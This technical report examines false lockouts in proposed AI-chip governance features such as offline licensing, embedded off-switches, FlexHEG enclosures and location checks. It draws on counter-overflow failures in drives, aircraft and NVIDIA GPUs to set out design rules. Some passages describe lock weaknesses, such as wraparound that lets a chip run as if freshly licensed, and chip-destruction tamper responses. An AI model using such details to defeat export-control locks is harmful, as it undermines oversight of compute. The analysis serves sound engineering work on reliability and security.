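# False Lockouts in AI Chip Governance Features: Causes, Failure Behavior and Validation

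## What chip governance features do and how they can lock out authorized users

A governance feature is hardware or firmware (the low-level code built into a device) that reports on or restricts a chip's use on behalf of a regulator, a treaty body or the chip's maker. The proposals concern AI accelerators, the specialized processors that train and run large AI models, of which the best known are NVIDIA's data-center graphics processors (GPUs). Some features would only report a chip's location or how it has been used. Others would keep the chip from computing unless it has a valid license, is in an approved location or shows no sign of tampering.

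Much of the interest in chip governance features comes from US export controls. Smugglers divert AI chips to China and other unauthorized countries, and *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats this as beyond dispute. The rest of the interest comes from researchers who expect that states may one day want to limit the training of dangerous AI systems, and who want rival states to be able to prove to each other that they are complying.

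A chip governance feature that can stop a smuggled chip can also stop or slow a chip whose use is authorized. This is called a false lockout. It may come from a bug in a counter, a clock that has drifted, an unreachable license server or an unusually slow network.

### Offline licensing, step by step

Offline licensing is the simplest lock that anyone has specified in detail. Aarne et al. and Kulp et al. proposed it, and Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned it into a minimal design that a chip maker could ship as a firmware update.

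A license in this design is a small file containing the ID of the one chip it is for, its own ID, and the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) it permits. The regulator signs the file with a private cryptographic key, and the chip's firmware uses the matching public key to check that the license is genuine. The chip doesn't need to contact anyone for this check, so an owner can get licenses by email for machines that have no network connection. Petrie's sample license permits 10^15 cycles, which is a little under eight days of work at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

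The chip then goes through this procedure:

1. At start-up, once it has verified its own firmware, the chip looks in its permanent memory for an unused license.
2. It applies four tests. The device ID must match the chip. The license ID must be higher than that of any license the chip has used before. The amount of computation must be plausible (a negative number is not). The signature must fit both the message and the regulator's key.
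3. If the license passes, the chip records its ID as used and adds the permitted cycles to its allowance, meaning the amount of licensed computation it has left.
4. The chip works normally while the allowance counts down. At zero it halts and looks for another license.
5. If it finds none, it sends an error message asking for one, and computes nothing until a valid license arrives.

The regulator withdraws permission by not issuing the next license, without ever sending an "off" command. Petrie's design counts clock cycles rather than a finer measure of work because every AI chip can count them, they track running time closely, and the aim is only to switch chips on or off.

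The first of Petrie's four design objectives is that approved owners should barely notice the mechanism. Mostly they wouldn't, but there are exceptions. When a chip loses power, it loses whatever remained on its current license, because saving the balance would take permanent memory that an attacker cannot rewrite. A data center with no spare licenses on its chips would therefore be falsely locked out after a power cut, so Petrie suggests storing several licenses on each chip. Petrie would also detect tampering by comparing several readings of usage and canceling the rest of the allowance when they disagree, so a chip that nobody has tampered with would lose its allowance if one meter were faulty.

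### Off-switches, enclosures and location checks

A firmware lock has a single point that an attacker needs to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes building thousands of copies of the lock into the silicon. Each copy is a security block, a small circuit that checks authorization and gates one essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data packets. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100. Each block generates a random number, the chip's owner sends it to the authorizer, and the authorizer returns a license valid only for that number. The block verifies the license and adds to its usage allowance, which starts at zero every time the chip powers on. Every block is therefore a deadman's switch, a lock that closes unless it keeps receiving authorization. Petrie sees no alternative,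 since nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. But this design can also lock out honest owners. If somebody destroyed every copy of the authorizer's keys, all the chips would stop for good, and a broken network connection would stop them once their current licenses ran out. Petrie suggests backing up the keys in several places and issuing licenses that last for days.

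Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, move the decision to a separate component. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors what goes in and out. It can sign claims about the work, such as that a model's training stayed under some amount of computation, or it can enforce rules. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the secrets inside, including the key with which the chip signs its claims. Optionally, it also blows many microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the chip. The guarantee processor may also have to install a firmware update every three months or so, and it blocks the chip if none comes. The companion volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie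 and Aarne, 2025), lists 25 design goals. Number 19 is that false positives in tamper detection and rule checks should be rare, but it gives no figure.

Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. Either a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the signed reply, or the chip sends the message and times the reply itself. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. It may be much closer, because a congested link, an indirect cable route or a busy processor can delay the reply and make the chip look farther away than it is. Petrie and colleagues expect the method typically to tell countries apart but not much more, with better precision where a landmark is close by. CSET puts the best case at about 20 miles, according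 to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Twenty miles of fibre add only about a third of a millisecond to the round trip, so even a small network delay can matter at that precision. In the enforced version, a chip that cannot show that it is in an allowed area goes into a restricted mode.

### Two kinds of error, and checks that cannot finish

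Any of these locks can be wrong in two ways.

| | The chip keeps running | The feature stops or slows the chip |
|---|---|---|
| **Use is authorized** | Correct | False lockout |
| **Use is not authorized** | Missed lockout | Correct |

Whether a user is authorized depends on the authority's decision, which may not have reached the chip. If a regulator refuses to renew a license and the chip halts, the halt is correct. If the regulator has approved the renewal but the chip halts because the regulator's server is down, the halt is a false lockout, even though the chip worked as designed. A feature can therefore pass every test of the chip alone and still lock out authorized users.

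In some checks, wrongly rejecting fewer authorized chips means wrongly accepting more unauthorized ones. A location check, for example, needs a cut-off for the reply time, and a longer cut-off passes more authorized chips but also more smuggled ones. Similarly, a less sensitive tamper sensor raises fewer false alarms but misses more tampering. Choosing the cut-off also sets the false-rejection rate, which is the share of checks on authorized chips that wrongly fail, even if no one has calculated it. Bugs in counters and license logic involve no such trade-off. In wraparound, for example, a counter passes its largest value and restarts at zero or at a negative number. Halting a chip because of this bug adds no security.

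Sometimes a check cannot be completed, for example because the landmark doesn't reply, the memory that holds the license record is unreadable, or the clock has lost battery power. A feature fails open if the chip keeps running in that case and fails closed if the chip stops. Offline licensing and the embedded off-switch both fail closed by design, since the chip runs only while it has proof of permission. Whether that is the right choice depends a good deal on how easily an attacker could make the check fail on purpose.

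### How much a lockout costs

At its mildest, a governance feature issues a warning and lets the chip keep running. A stronger response is to slow the chip or restrict what it can do. Petrie and colleagues sketch a baseline ruleset for chips with expired licenses, under which small clusters, or workloads that the authorities have signed as safe, could keep running. They want to limit the issuing authority's power over chip owners, and they compare the ruleset to a bill of rights. The baseline would also soften a false lockout for customers whose work fits within it.

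A reversible stop halts the chip completely until it receives a valid license. Examples include the zero allowance in offline licensing and the expiry of a lease, a short permission that must be renewed. The stop leaves the hardware intact, but it can still harm users. A training run that loses some of its chips can lose all the work since its last saved copy, and a hospital or bank that depends on the service still has an outage.

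A lockout is permanent when no later valid license can undo it, because the feature has erased a key, blown a fuse or used up a counter. Tamper responses are the obvious example. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey of the field, describes responses ranging from deleting sensitive data to self-destruction. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to destroy a chip: capacitors that discharge an excessive voltage into critical components, fuse-like memory bits spread through the chip that make it inoperable once set, or a coating of nanothermite, a reactive material that burns out parts of the chip when a small electrical pulse ignites it. They think visible traces of tampering are enough when the purpose is to verify what somebody did, but that destruction is necessary when the enclosure has to guarantee future behavior against an owner who is willing to break into it openly.

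Less drastic designs can also leave a chip unusable. An enclosure that only wipes the signing key leaves the hardware working, but if the regulator issues licenses only to chips that can produce their own signatures, the chip cannot get one until somebody gives it a new identity. In Petrie's firmware design, the safest place to record used licenses is fuse memory, which can only be written once and may have just tens or hundreds of bits to spare. When those run out, the chip cannot accept another license.

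In FlexHEG, Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper circuits self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor so that attackers cannot trigger them remotely. This separation should also keep an ordinary bug in the rule-checking software from burning out a fleet of chips, though it does not protect against a bug in the tamper circuits themselves.

### Why a bug stops a fleet and a worn part stops one chip

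Physical parts fail at different times because no two are exactly alike. Solder may crack sooner in one unit, a fan may clog sooner in another, and a third may have had a marginal memory cell from the start. Copies of the same firmware are identical, so if it mishandles a certain date, every chip that runs it mishandles that date.

Failures that hit all chips at once are harder to prepare for than independent failures, even when the average failure rate is the same. In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips, suppose each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day, independently of the others. About ten chips fail per day, and hardly ever as many as 30, so the operator can keep some spares and send a technician to replace the failed chips. If the chips instead never wear out but share a bug that has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of being triggered in all of them, the average is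 still ten failures a day. But the operator sees no failures for about 27 years on average, and then all 100,000 chips fail on the same day. No sensible stock of spares would cover that, and a reliability figure that reports only the average would not reveal the risk.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault strikes many units together, so that redundancy among them does not help. How closely together depends on the trigger. A calendar date, or a bad update sent to everyone, hits the whole fleet at once. A count of operating hours hits chips in the order in which their owners switched them on, which for a large cluster may mean over a few days or weeks. (This has happened in data storage, where a firmware counter disabled certain Hewlett Packard Enterprise drives once they had run for a fixed number of hours.)

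Nearly all the redundancy in the AI chip proposals is meant to stop attackers, and it can make false lockouts more likely. An attacker has to get past most of a chip's security blocks, but the honest owner needs practically all of them to open, because in Petrie's design each block controls something the chip needs to compute correctly. If each block wrongly rejects a valid license with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then the probability that at least one of *n* blocks stays shut is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly *n* × *p* when *n* × *p* is small. With 10,000 blocks and an error rate of one in a million, about 1% of renewals would leave at least one block shut, which is three or four times a year for a chip that renews daily. Retrying would usually clear a random error like this, but not a design error, which all the identical blocks would share.

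Using a variety of designs or keys can reduce false lockouts or make them more likely, depending on the arrangement. Petrie and Aarne mention using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which run the same instructions and decide what to do by a two-out-of-three vote. The vote can override a fault in one manufacturer's hardware, but not an error in the instructions, which would lead all three processors to the same wrong answer. Petrie's off-switch also mixes several block designs on one chip so that no single weakness unlocks it, but these blocks don't vote, so each added design is another that can lock by mistake. Petrie's idea of using different authorization keys for different batches of chips is more helpful to honest owners. It is meant to limit the damage from a stolen key, and it would limit the damage from a lost key equally well.

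### What exists in December 2026

The main legislative proposal in the United States is the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to one year after enactment to require that exported chips carry a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits, and Rehman reads the bill as letting the department choose any one of these. The passages that Rehman quotes do not require a chip to stop working if it has been diverted.

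The bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defense bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A month later Rehman described the Chip Security Act as still under negotiation, with a final text due in December. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed for the first time a slate of chip bills that lawmakers want in the package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report.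 At that point the Act was not yet law, and its inclusion in the defense bill was undecided.

Without waiting for Congress, NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it will require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. The company gave no start date for the requirement, Voltgrid News reports. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described Fleet Intelligence as opt-in software when it began in 2025. It collects readings such as power draw, temperature and memory errors, and checks cryptographically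 that each GPU is running approved firmware, according to Converge Digest. It determines location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

These features only report, so if Fleet Intelligence places an honest customer's chips in the wrong country, the chips keep running while NVIDIA or an auditor questions the customer. CSET similarly recommends using location checks to generate leads for physical inspections. A feature that stops chips leaves no time for a person to notice the mistake first. Petrie and Aarne point out that reporting errors could also stop chips if a regulator made each new license conditional on evidence from verification software.

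As far as public evidence shows, no stopping mechanism of the kind this section describes is running on AI chips at scale. NVIDIA says its GPUs contain no kill switch, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that they never should, because such a switch would be a single point of failure and a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. The company has a commercial interest in that position, but the worry about single points of failure is sound. Reports on NVIDIA's tracking service, such as Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, repeat that the service has no kill switch. The closest deployed mechanism is probably the limit on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA built into some of its graphics cards in 2021. Petrie cites it as harder to engineer than offline licensing because it had to tell one workload from another.

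Estimates of how soon this could change vary widely. In 2024, Petrie thought a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, and judged from public documents that the H100 already had the necessary security hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, is less optimistic. It classes on-chip metering, the counting of work that any allowance depends on, as "requires R&D", notes the absence of functional prototypes, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development plus another four years for wide deployment. The two may disagree less than they appear to, because Petrie was estimating the time for the least ambitious version, while Ansari was rating a whole class of designs meant to withstand determined adversaries. Nobody has yet measured how often such a lock stops the wrong chip.

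## Checking the counters

Nearly every lock described so far depends on a count. Offline licensing counts the cycles a chip has left, compares license IDs by number, and may record each used license in memory that the chip can write only once. Counting errors have made storage drives fail, put an airliner's power supply at risk, and hung clusters of NVIDIA's AI chips. None of those devices contained a governance feature, but in each case a number inside the device reached some value and the device failed through no fault of its owner.

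### How a counter wraps

A counter with *n* bits can represent 2^*n* values, from 0 to 2^*n* − 1. A four-bit counter runs from 0000 (zero) to 1111 (fifteen). Adding one to 1111 should give 10000, but the counter has no fifth bit to hold the leading 1, so the hardware drops it and the count returns to zero, usually with no error message.

Programs that need negative numbers use signed counters, in which the top bit has a negative weight. In a four-bit counter that bit is worth −8, so the largest value is 0111, or 7, and adding one gives 1000, or −8. Counting up from zero, a signed counter therefore wraps after half as many steps as an unsigned one, and it lands on the most negative number it can hold.

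The time to the first wrap depends on the width of the counter and the speed of the count:

| Width | What it counts | First wrap after |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, signed | Hours | 32,768 hours (about 3.7 years) |
| 32 bits, signed | Hundredths of a second | 248.6 days |
| 32 bits | Milliseconds | 49.7 days |
| 32 bits | Cycles at 1.98 GHz | 2.2 seconds |
| 50 bits | Cycles at 1.98 GHz | 6.6 days |
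| 64 bits | Cycles at 1.98 GHz | About 295 years |

Counters that take months or years to wrap are more dangerous than one that wraps every two seconds, which a developer will notice on the first day of work. A device with a slow counter can pass all its ordinary tests and ship in large numbers before any unit is old enough to fail.

### Storage drives that stopped at a fixed hour

In November 2019, a supplier told Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) about a firmware defect that made some solid-state drives (SSDs) fail after 32,768 hours of operation. HPE warned customers in a bulletin, quoted in The Register's *Gospel according to HPE*, that "neither the SSD nor the data can be recovered." HPE added that drives put into service together would probably fail at nearly the same time.

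Because of the problem described in that second warning, data centers' usual protection against drive failures, RAID, may not work. RAID spreads data over several drives with enough redundancy to rebuild a lost one. A common version, RAID-5, survives one failed drive but not two. Drives installed together are the same age, so a fault triggered by age can disable several at once.

HPE blamed the supplier's firmware and did not explain the mechanism. But 32,768 is 2^15, the first number too large for a signed 16-bit counter. The Register guessed that an integer counter was at fault and asked HPE, which had not answered when the article appeared. The guess is very probably right, since an unrelated limit would be unlikely to fall exactly on a power of two. But it doesn't fully explain the failure. A drive could have kept storing data with its age recorded as −32,768 hours, so some other part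 of the firmware must have mishandled the number.

In March 2020, HPE announced another fault, this time at 40,000 hours. Its bulletin, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Some SAS SSDs From HPE and Other Companies* (2020), called the two faults unrelated, although the drives failed in a similar way and again neither drive nor data was recoverable. The binary explanation doesn't work for this fault, because 40,000 is not close to a power of two. Cisco, which also sold affected drives, attributed the failure to an industry-wide bug that produced an invalid index at 40,000 hours. Dell gave a more specific explanation. According to AnandTech's *Dell & HPE Issue Updates to Fix 40K Hour Runtime Flaw*, the firmware checked the position in a circular buffer, a list that returns to its first slot after its last. The check should have used *N* as the maximum position but used *N* − 1, so it rejected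 a valid position when the drive reached it.

Of the storage failures, this one is the closest to a false lockout, because the drive was healthy and its data was intact until a faulty check stopped it. HPE calculated from shipping dates that, apart from one product line, no drive would reach 40,000 hours before October 2020, which left owners about seven months to install new firmware.

A third HPE fault, at 70,000 hours, caused only a temporary loss of operation, according to HPE's advisory, which the defect database BugZero reproduces. The firmware update that prevents the failure also restores a failed drive, presumably because the drive can still accept new firmware after it stops serving data. In chip governance terms, the first two faults were permanent lockouts and the third was reversible, although all three occurred at a fixed age.

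Counters that track something other than age are harder to anticipate. A Cisco (2020) field notice describes drives in network switches that hang when a counter reaches 1,700 hours of accumulated idle time. A laboratory that tests drives by keeping them busy would barely advance that counter. In another Cisco case, which BugZero also records, drives in firewalls hang at about 28,224 hours. Switching the firewall off and on fixes the problem for exactly 1,008 hours (six weeks), then the drive hangs again. An operator who saw only the first recovery could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

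### Four controllers with the same age

A counter overflow can disable redundant units at the same time, as the Boeing 787 shows. Each of its four main generators has a control unit with a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If all four units had been powered up at the same time, they would enter failsafe mode together, and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, in any phase of flight. Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in the Federal Register in 2015 that it could lead to loss of control.

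The FAA did not give the counter's width or unit. A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second fits well, since it overflows after 2^31 hundredths, or 248.55 days. An unsigned 32-bit counter that ticks 200 times a second also fits, since it overflows after the same time. This inference is safer than the one about HPE's drives because the FAA confirmed that a counter overflows.

Each control unit presumably behaved as its designers intended, entering a safe state when it met a condition it could not handle. That is sensible when only one of the four units does it, because the other three keep running. The designers of an AI chip lock face the same problem on a larger scale, since a cluster operator may power up thousands of chips within minutes.

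As a remedy, the FAA required operators to cut the aircraft's electrical power completely at least every 120 days, which took about an hour of work. The interval allowed for one missed shutdown, since the next would come at 240 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave operators until November 2019 to install new software in all six of the aircraft's generator control units, so some 787s may have depended on scheduled restarts for four and a half years.

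### AI chips that hang after 66 days

A similar fault has already occurred in AI chips. Users of NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell-generation data-center GPU, found that after about 66 days of uptime their jobs failed and nvidia-smi, the standard tool for querying a GPU, stopped responding. In a comment later shared on the forum Hacker News, one user described a cluster of 256 GPUs on which all jobs began to fail at day 66.

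Google Cloud, which rents out machines with B200s, tells customers that NVIDIA has identified two firmware issues in the chip. It tells customers whose work is interrupted to check whether the machine has been up for more than 65 days or its logs show a particular error code, and to reset the GPUs in either case. To prevent further interruptions, it recommends a reset at least once every 60 days. The remedy for the 787 was also a regular reset, but the margin here is smaller, because a customer who skips one reset would go 120 days without one and hit the fault long before then.

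NVIDIA also attributes the problem to firmware, where one counting error affected three product lines. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists a fix for hangs after more than 60 days of uptime. In its notes for the related B300 system, NVIDIA traces the bug to the small program that manages NVLink, the high-speed connection between GPUs. The error is in a counter of the total time spent processing NVLink messages. For the GB300, NVIDIA (2026) describes a crash at about 67 days and a correction to how the firmware handles overflow.

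Users had reported the hang as issue 971 in NVIDIA's public driver repository, and a contributor offered a different explanation in pull request 1014. The driver reads the time from a Linux counter of clock ticks. If that counter had 32 bits and ticked 750 times a second, it would wrap after 66.3 days, and time would seem to jump backward. The contributor proposed switching to a 64-bit clock. A reviewer questioned whether anyone runs Linux at 750 ticks a second, and objected that the bug was not in this code because the driver supports only 64-bit systems, where the counter has 64 bits and will not overflow.

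The reviewer's objections are convincing, and so is NVIDIA's account, which identifies a particular counter and comes with a fix that the company says it verified. The arithmetic behind the rival theory was also inexact. A Hacker News commenter replying to tosh in *Nvidia-smi hangs indefinitely after ~66 days* calculated that a 750-tick counter would wrap after 66 days, 6 hours and 43 minutes, but users had reported about 66 days and 12 hours in one case and 66 days and 10 hours in another. Some variation makes sense if the counter measures time spent on messages, since that would depend somewhat on the workload.

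There are so many possible units and tick rates that engineers can nearly always find a power of two close to an observed lifetime. A match can help them decide where to look first, but releasing a firmware fix based on the match alone would be a mistake.

### Errors that disable the check

Counter errors can also disable a safeguard. A well-known example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, traced one of them to a one-byte variable. During treatment setup, the software repeatedly added one to this variable and checked the position of the beam-shaping equipment only if the result was not zero. One byte holds 256 values, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the software skipped the check. In January 1987, an operator in Yakima, Washington,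 pressed the "set" button when the variable was at zero, and the beam came on with the equipment in the wrong position. Setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding one removed the fault.

The equivalent in a chip lock is a missed lockout, and an allowance that counts down can easily cause one. Suppose the firmware subtracts 1.98 million cycles from the allowance every millisecond and halts the chip when the result is exactly zero. The last subtraction will almost always overshoot zero. If the allowance is at 500,000 and cannot go negative, the subtraction wraps it around to nearly its maximum, and the chip keeps running as if it had received a new license.

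Some NVIDIA H100s have reported 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 corrected memory errors, or 2^64 − 1, according to Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* (2025). A program can produce this value by subtracting one from an unsigned 64-bit counter at zero, or by printing an error code of −1 as an unsigned 64-bit number. Dell says only that the chip's driver miscalculates the count and a newer driver corrects it.

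The H100s kept working because nothing depended on the number. A lock that used it as an allowance would let the chip run practically forever, while a lock that used it as a count of suspicious events would stop the chip, because the number would exceed any limit. A false stop is realistic for the tamper check in Petrie's firmware design, which cancels the allowance when usage meters disagree. One meter with a bad subtraction would trigger the check, and so would two correct meters of different widths, unless the firmware compares only the bits they have in common. A 32-bit and a 64-bit count of the same cycles agree for 2.2 seconds and then differ by more than four billion.

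### When a second license shortens the first

Petrie's sample license for 10^15 cycles is a good test of counter width. It lasts 5.8 days at 1.98 GHz, roughly the top speed of an H100, but the number is far too large for 32 bits. If the firmware kept only the lowest 32 bits, the chip would receive 2,764,472,320 cycles and stop after 1.4 seconds. If it read those bits as a signed number, the amount would be negative, and the chip would reject the license under Petrie's rule that the amount must be plausible. Either way, a genuine license from the regulator would fail on every chip with that firmware.

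The smallest counter that can hold the license has 50 bits, with a maximum of about 1.126 × 10^15. Whether 50 bits are enough depends on when the chip adds the next license. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip checks for a license only at start-up or when the allowance reaches zero, so the counter never has to hold more than one. In Petrie's embedded off-switch design, each security block adds to its allowance whenever a valid license arrives. Reusing the 50-bit counter there would be a serious bug, because it could overflow if a new license arrived before the previous one was used up.

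Suppose a block receives one license and then immediately receives another. The sum should be 2 × 10^15, but the counter wraps at 2^50 and holds 2 × 10^15 − 2^50, or about 8.7 × 10^14, which is less than it held before the second license arrived. The owner has lost more than one license's worth, and the block will not accept either license again.

The general pattern is odder. Since 10^15 is 2^50 minus about 1.26 × 10^14, a license that makes the counter wrap has the effect of *subtracting* 1.26 × 10^14 cycles, or 17.7 hours of work. Consider three owners with this chip:

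- The first renews with 12 hours left. The sum still fits, and the chip has 6.3 days.
- The second renews with 18 hours left. The counter wraps, and the chip stops about 20 minutes later.
- The third renews with the full 5.8 days left, and ends up with 5.1 days.

The most careful owners lose time, and those who renew shortly before the 17.7-hour mark lose the most. A test that always waits for the allowance to run out before supplying another license would never reveal the bug. Having thousands of security blocks on the chip would not protect against it, because they would all make the same calculation.

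### Running out of one-time memory

Some counters fail by filling up. One example is the write-once memory, made of fuses or antifuses, where a chip records used licenses. An ordinary ten-bit counter can count to 1,023 because it reuses its bits. Write-once bits cannot be reset, so in the simple scheme, where each license uses up one bit, 2,000 bits can record at most 2,000 licenses.

Petrie describes a version of the security block that works without a random number generator. Each license uses up one antifuse bit, and Petrie estimates that 2,000 bits are enough for daily licenses over five years. That is 1,825 licenses, which leaves 175 bits to spare.

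Restarts use up the spare bits because they reset a security block's allowance to zero. If the authorizer issues licenses on a fixed daily schedule and every unplanned restart requires one more, 175 spare bits cover one such restart about every 10 days. A chip that restarts twice a week would run out of bits after about four and a quarter years, and one that restarts every day would run out in less than three years. The chip is then permanently locked out, because the block cannot record new licenses even though the authorizer can still sign them.

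How many restarts the spare bits cover depends heavily on the renewal policy. If each license is good for 24 hours of running from the moment it arrives, a restart at a random time wastes half a license on average, and the same 175 bits cover a restart about every five days. An operator who plans a restart for just before a license runs out wastes almost nothing. This timing would matter to anyone following advice like Google Cloud's, because a reset every 60 days means 30 resets in five years. If each one cleared the allowance and came at a bad time, working around one counter bug would use 30 of the 175 spare bits.

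Failed renewals may also use up bits. If random errors leave one of a chip's 10,000 blocks shut at 1% of daily renewals, and the chip then repeats the renewal for every block, the other blocks each burn an extra bit, which adds up to about 18 bits per block over five years. Repeating the renewal only for the block that failed avoids this.

The firmware design can use only the few fuse bits that existing chips have to spare. With 100 bits, licenses of 5.8 days would last a little over a year and a half. Lasting five years would require licenses of more than 18 days, with no bits in reserve. Petrie proposes these longer licenses to get around the shortage. However, they let a smuggled chip run for longer after the regulator stops issuing licenses, and a power cut on the first day of a license wastes more than two weeks of an honest owner's allowance.

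In Petrie's version without cryptography, the authorizer and the block share a 10,000-bit secret, and each monthly license reveals up to 50 bits of it. Petrie plans for about 100 licenses in five years, assuming few resets. Sixty cover the monthly renewals, which leaves 40 for restarts, or one every six or seven weeks. After 100 licenses, up to half of the secret is public and an attacker would need about 2^25 guesses to forge a license, so Petrie adds a delay to every attempt. If an honest owner needs a 101st license, the authorizer can still issue one, but that makes the block easier for others to unlock. Refusing would cause a false lockout.

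License IDs can also run out if they must always increase. A regulator that numbered all its licenses in one series and issued a million a day would use up every 32-bit ID in under 12 years. After that, new IDs would wrap around to low numbers, and the chips would reject them as old.

### Design rules

Making the counters wide enough prevents most of these failures. The designer has to size each counter for the largest value it could reach in the chip's life, including every license an owner might load in advance. Sixty-four bits are ample for clock cycles. Compared with 50 bits, they add perhaps 1 or 2% to a security block of 40,000 transistors. The width has to be the same everywhere the number goes, including the license file, the firmware's variables and any register that passes the value along. If a 64-bit counter sits behind a 32-bit connection, the firmware reads it in two halves,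 and if the lower half wraps between the two readings, the combined value is wrong by 2^32. The usual solution is to read the upper half again and repeat the whole reading if it has changed.

If a regulator wants to limit how much allowance an owner can stockpile, an explicit limit is much safer than a narrow counter, because the chip can refuse a license that would exceed the limit, leave that license unused, and accept it later.

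Where a counter could still reach its end, it should saturate, which means that it stays at its largest or smallest value and does not wrap. In the 50-bit example, saturation would leave the owner with 6.6 days after the second license. That wastes part of the license, so refusing it is better, but no owner would lose time by renewing. At the other end, an allowance that saturates at zero cannot turn into a huge one. Saturation is the wrong choice for a clock, since a clock that stops at its maximum would let a lease run forever. (Calendar dates and expiry have further problems of their own.)

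Time counters that do wrap need a wrap-safe comparison. An 8-bit counter, for example, wraps at 256. If a permission starts at tick 250 and lasts for 20 ticks, its deadline is tick 270, which the counter stores as 14. At tick 251, an ordinary comparison would make the permission appear expired, 19 ticks too early, because 251 is greater than 14. A wrap-safe comparison subtracts the deadline from the current time and treats the result as a signed number. Here 251 − 14 is 237, which is −19 as a signed 8-bit number, so the deadline is still 19 ticks away. A commenter in a thread started by tosh pointed out that Linux has standard functions for this.

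The method works only if the two times are less than half the counter's range apart. Half the range of a 32-bit millisecond counter is 24.9 days, so a 30-day lease would look expired from the moment it began. License IDs should never use this method, because once the IDs had advanced by more than half the range, the oldest licenses would count as new again and an owner could reuse them. IDs need enough bits that they never wrap.

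Starting counters at different values can keep a remaining bug from disabling every unit at once. If the four control units on a 787 had done this, they would have failed one at a time. For AI chips, the benefit depends on the workload. In a fleet of 100,000 chips with a fault at 66 days, random starting values would spread the failures out to about 1,500 chips a day. A service that answers users' queries could probably absorb that, but a training run that needs 10,000 of those chips at once would lose one about every ten minutes. Its operator might well prefer a single stop every 66 days.

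It would be better to start the counters on a small share of such a fleet's chips a few weeks ahead, so that those chips reach any limit first and the operator has time to reset the rest. Linux similarly starts its 32-bit tick count five minutes before the wrap on every machine, so that programmers see wraparound bugs soon after start-up. This works only for raw counts of time or events, which the firmware can correct for the offset, and not for the allowance itself.

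The firmware also has to reapply the offset at every power-on, because a power cut resets all the counters at once. A commenter in the same Hacker News thread described this happening at a company where each computer had a security chip holding cryptographic keys. For months the chips had failed occasionally, apparently at random, and only unplugging a machine helped. Then the building lost power, and 49 days and a few hours later every machine failed at the same time.

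## Checking the clocks and expiry dates

A license for a fixed number of cycles needs only a working counter, but a license that ends on a set date, such as 31 March, also needs a clock. So does FlexHEG's rule that a chip must receive new firmware about every three months. Petrie and Aarne put accurate timekeeping third on their list of design goals because some guarantees depend on time, but the list does not specify a tolerance.

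### How a chip can know the time

The cheapest source of time is a battery-backed clock. A small battery keeps a quartz oscillator and a counter running while the machine is off. The clock needs no network, but it drifts because no crystal vibrates at exactly its nominal rate. When the battery dies, the clock loses the date at the next power cut and restarts from a default such as 1 January 2000. Batteries wear out at different times, but nobody notices a dead one while the power stays on. A data center that is several years old could have hundreds of dead batteries, and a single power cut would reset all those clocks at once.

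A chip can also request the time from a trusted server, which signs its reply. An attacker could record today's signed reply and replay it next year, so the chip sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the server signs the nonce together with the time. The server cannot have signed the reply before the chip sent the request, so the time is out of date by at most the length of the round trip. That might be 40 milliseconds on a good network, or a day if the owner carries the messages by hand. If the server's clock is wrong, every chip that requests the time gets the same wrong time with a valid signature.

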